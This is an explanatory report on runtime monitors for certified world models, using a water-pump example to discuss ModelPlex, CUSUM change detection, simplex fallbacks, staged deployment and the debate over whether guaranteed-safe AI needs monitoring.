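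The monitor checks whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one. Answering this directly would mean solving differential equations while the tank fills. ModelPlex therefore uses a theorem prover to reduce the question to arithmetic in advance, with a proof that the reduction is correct. If t is the time since the last decision, the main conditions for the tank are

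−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x_before)/ε

x_after = x_before + f × t

0 ≤ t ≤ ε

If the model's equations hold, the safety proof covers what has just happened. Suppose the controller lets in 0.5 litres per second for 10 seconds, but the level rises by 7 litres instead of 5. The equation fails and the monitor raises an alarm, even if the people who built the model did not consider a second source of water.

ModelPlex also derives a controller monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the valves and can replace an unsafe one. Wrong predictions about the water are harder to handle, because the sensors reveal them only after the water has moved. A third monitor, the prediction monitor, therefore tests whether a command could lead to harm before the next check if the real system deviates from the model by up to a set limit. Mitsch and Platzer stress that no guarantee is possible without such a limit.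 For the pump, a limit of 2.5 would permit a setting of 3, because 1.5 + 2.5 = 4, but the real deviation averages 4.5. The engineers would have to choose the limit, which is difficult.

Sensor errors make small omissions harder to see. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), a monitor checks another aircraft's speed, which the model assumes is constant, using a sensor that can be off by 0.1. Two successive readings can differ by 0.2 without contradicting the model. If the monitor compares only successive readings, a true speed of 0.5 could drift by as much as 2 over nine steps without an alarm. An improved version tracks the range of speeds compatible with all the readings so far and detects the drift much sooner.

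### False alarms and delay

The pump's pressure varies at random, so a monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is three certified standard deviations from the prediction, there will be a false alarm about once in 370 readings even when the model is correct. At one reading a minute, that is about every six hours, and the staff would soon start ignoring the alarms.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a better method in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. The engineers choose two distributions for the readings, p₀ if the model is right and p₁ if it is wrong in a particular way. After each reading y, the monitor updates a running total

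S_new = max(0, S_old + log(p₁(y)/p₀(y)))

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Readings that fit p₁ better push the total up, and the others push it down, but never below zero. Years of normal operation therefore can't build up a credit that would delay a later alarm.

If the engineers want to detect an unexplained rise of 0.3 in the pressure, a reading that is r above the prediction adds 3r − 0.45 to the total. On average, each reading changes the total by −0.45 if the model is right and by +0.45 if the pressure has risen by 0.3.

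The average time to a false alarm is at least e^h readings. To have no more than one a year on average, or one in 525,600 readings, the engineers can set h to 13.2. More generally, if they allow one false alarm in γ readings, the average delay before a real change causes an alarm is roughly

delay ≈ log γ / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p₁ from p₀, the average evidence that each reading provides against the model. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in these terms: the monitor has to collect log γ units of evidence and gets D units per reading. For the rise of 0.3, D is 0.45 and the delay about 29 readings. An upper bound in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) guarantees an average of no more than 34.

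Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, no method can have a much shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) states that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

| What the model omits | Evidence per reading (D) | Approximate delay at one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|
| A cause that raises pressure by 0.03 | 0.0045 | 2,900 readings, or two days |
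| A cause that raises pressure by 0.3 | 0.45 | 29 readings |
| The side channel, with the pump at 0 | 9.7 | One or two readings |
| The side channel, with the pump at 3 | 111 | One reading |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer delays the detection of a rise of 0.3 by only ten readings. The size of the rise affects the delay far more, because a rise one-tenth as large takes 100 times as long to detect. These figures assume independent readings and a p₁ that describes the actual fault. Engineers who do not know what is missing have to guess p₁ or run several monitors with different guesses.

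### Handing over control

Engineers developed the simplex architecture in the 1990s to get the benefits of a complicated controller without having to trust it. It pairs that controller with a simpler, verified one, and a switching rule determines which one runs. The rule has to switch while the simple controller can still bring the system back to safety. In one version, a program repeatedly checks that the simple controller could still recover the system after the complicated controller's next two steps, so nobody has to prove that the complicated controller is safe in the long run.

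*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares this with ModelPlex, which also switches to a fallback but checks the behaviour of the physical system as well as the controller's decisions. Both depend on knowing which states the fallback can recover from, and engineers usually work that out from a model. If that model has the same omission, the fallback may fail too.

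For example, the pump engineers might choose a fixed setting of 0 as their backup. In their model, the limit is more than 12 standard deviations away at that setting, but the real pressure would exceed it about once in 220 readings. The feedback controller described earlier is a better backup because it tolerates a wide range of pump effects. The operators are the safest backup, if the company still employs them, because they can see the side channel. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues likewise recommend that the backup's world model make weaker assumptions about the surroundings than the main model does.

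### Starting the pump at a low setting

The company could also introduce the controller in stages, starting at a setting where high pressure is unlikely and raising it only if the readings agree with the model. The next table assumes that the inflow varies independently from one reading to the next, and that the alarm goes off at three certified standard deviations.

| Pump setting | Chance that a reading triggers the alarm | Chance that it exceeds the limit | Chance that the first alarm is already a violation |
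|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 70% | 0.005% | 1 in 15,000 |
| 0 | 54% | 0.5% | 1 in 120 |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 1 in 7 |
| 3 | 99% | 90% | 9 in 10 |

At a setting of 0, five readings would expose the fault with 98% probability. If the model were correct, they would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time. The fault shows even at this normal setting because the certified model has the wrong scatter as well as the wrong slope. A setting of −1 is better because the model's prediction for the mean is also wrong there and the limit is further away, but the company would have to accept less water for a few minutes.

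If the inflow changes only with the seasons, however, all five readings share the same inflow. In a season when it is near normal, they would all be close to the prediction. A trial of five readings at a setting of 0 would therefore miss the fault about 40% of the time instead of 2%, and waiting another day would help little.

The readings would still offer a clue because they would vary too little. Their standard deviation would be 0.10 instead of the certified 0.32, since much of the scatter in the logs came from the operators' changes to the pump. A CUSUM designed to detect a drop in variance could do so in about 19 readings. But most alarms respond only to readings far from the prediction, and an engineer might take the steady pressure as a good sign.

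A small increase in the setting would be more revealing. Going from 0 to 0.5 should raise the pressure by 0.25 according to the model, but would actually raise it by 1. With ten readings at each setting, this difference is more than five standard errors. The increase works like a small version of the randomised trial, as long as the inflow stays the same throughout. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a related precaution of approving an AI system for a limited period and moving it to a safe state unless it passes verification again. The company could use such periods to ensure each stage includes a wet season.

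### Slow, rare and irreversible harms

The pump example shows that a monitor can prevent harm only if the omission disturbs something the system measures before the harm occurs. The system must also still be able to reach a safe state when the alarm sounds, and the backup must not depend on the same omission. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly argues that monitors should check a model's critical assumptions during use, because better-calibrated probabilities cannot reveal a hazard that the model cannot represent.

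Slow harms leave plenty of time to detect an omission. If a hidden cause raised the pressure by 0.03 and wore out the pipe over ten years, a CUSUM could detect it in about two days. The company could easily lose this advantage by refitting the model to recent readings every month, because the higher pressure would become part of the model's baseline. If the harm came from corrosion that didn't affect the pressure, the gauge would give no warning.

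Whether monitoring catches a rare harm in time depends on how quickly the harm develops. Suppose a storm that comes once in 20 years sends water into the pipe by a route missing from the model. Monitoring through nineteen quiet years would give no information about the storm. If the storm raised the pressure by 1 unit a minute from normal, the alarm could sound after one minute, leaving three minutes for the backup to act. At 5 units a minute, the first unusual reading would already be above the limit. More frequent readings would help only if the backup could act equally fast.

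Monitoring can prevent an irreversible harm only if the omission first produces a harmless warning sign. The pump provides one, because its model makes visible errors at settings where the pressure is safe. The DNA synthesis system discussed earlier might give no such warning. If its world model left out one of a virus's routes into human cells, every measurement inside the machine could match the predictions, and the first evidence of the omission might be a sick patient. Running the machine slowly at first would not make that evidence safer to collect. For such harms, the company would need to find the omission before use or prevent the harm some other way.

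Zou adds that a system must also work out what a change in conditions means for safe operation. The staff can't tell from the pump's alarm whether they have a broken gauge or a second source of water. Lowering the pump is a sensible response to both, but a car that stops suddenly because of a faulty sensor may cause an accident.

### Tests on models with a missing cause

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, tested monitors on models with a cause deliberately left out. Their method resembles gambling. A player starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new observation, at odds that would give no expected profit if the model were right. If the money ever reaches 20 units, the monitor raises an alarm. If the model is correct, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%, however long the system runs.

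In one example, an agent moves left or right along a line. According to the model, each move succeeds between 65% and 85% of the time, but a wind that the model omits makes moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. When the agent usually tried to go left, detection times varied widely between monitors.

| What the monitor uses | Average steps to an alarm |
|---|---|
| The true effect of the wind, as an ideal comparison | About 130 |
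| The agent's position and the model's predicted probabilities | About 350 |
| Only the predicted probabilities | About 1,200 |
| Separate estimates for every position and move | About 2,100 |

The last monitor was slow because it had to learn about the wind again at every position. The monitor that used only the predicted probabilities could never detect the wind when the agent went left and right equally often. The model's errors in the two directions cancelled out, so outcomes with a predicted chance of 25% did happen 25% of the time.

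Kurečka and colleagues' main experiments covered 925 combinations of environment, model and error, with 300 runs of up to 10,000 steps for each. False alarms stayed below 5% throughout. Their general-purpose monitor missed 5% of the runs in which an ideal monitor, which had access to the truth, raised an alarm. Two earlier designs missed 16% and 22%. In the worlds with an omitted wind, adding the agent's position nearly doubled the number of runs in which the monitor detected the error.

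These are good results for detecting an omission without naming it, although someone had to guess that position might matter. The equivalent for the pump would be to give the monitor the time of year or recent rainfall, which an engineer who had never heard of the side channel might still think to do.

The models in this study also allow a range of probabilities, which exposes a conflict between bounding and monitoring. If the pump engineers widened their model to permit any pressure within 3 of the prediction, 5% of readings at a setting of 0 would contradict it, down from 54%. About one in 11 first alarms would then be a violation. They could certify against the wide model and monitor against the narrow one, but they would have to accept alarms that did not invalidate the certificate.

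There is less evidence about the neural networks that many AI systems use as world models. Kurečka and colleagues mention them only as a possible future application. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) reports that monitors based on simpler learned models were more accurate than alternatives without a model. *Sentinel*, a monitor from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), detected over 97% of previously unknown failures in simulated and real robots. But Sentinel tracks the robot's behaviour and task progress, so this figure does not measure how often a monitor would find an error in a world model.

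*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes updating a certificate continuously as an agent learns. In its example, a delivery robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data. The paper reports no experiments. Its method would help with places the data do not cover, but it would not flag the pump at a setting of 0, for which the company has more data than for almost any other setting.

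### Whether a guarantee should need a monitor

Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but argues that it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. If the chance of harm is 10⁻¹⁵, there is no reason to add a monitor and a backup, so anyone who insists on them must think the real chance is much higher.

Defenders reply that this is defence in depth, because the monitor checks for evidence that the certificate's assumptions have failed. ModelPlex shows how a proof can cover the controller, monitor and backup together, provided that the sensors are not faulty and the real system departs from the model only within a fixed limit. ARIA's programme also aims to cover all three together.

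The reply justifies the monitor, but it also supports part of the objection, because it implies that the certified figure is not the probability of harm. At least one researcher who works on guaranteed-safe AI has accepted that "guaranteed" is a misleading name for one layer of protection among several. A more honest safety case would give the probability that the model is wrong and how often the monitor would fail to catch the error in time.

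With a 1% chance of an omission like the inflow, starting the pump at 3 carried a risk of 0.9%. If the controller starts at −1 with independent readings, and the operators take over at the first alarm, the risk falls to about 0.01 × 1/15,000, or less than one in a million. The certificate is the same in both cases, so all of the improvement comes from the monitor and the low starting point.
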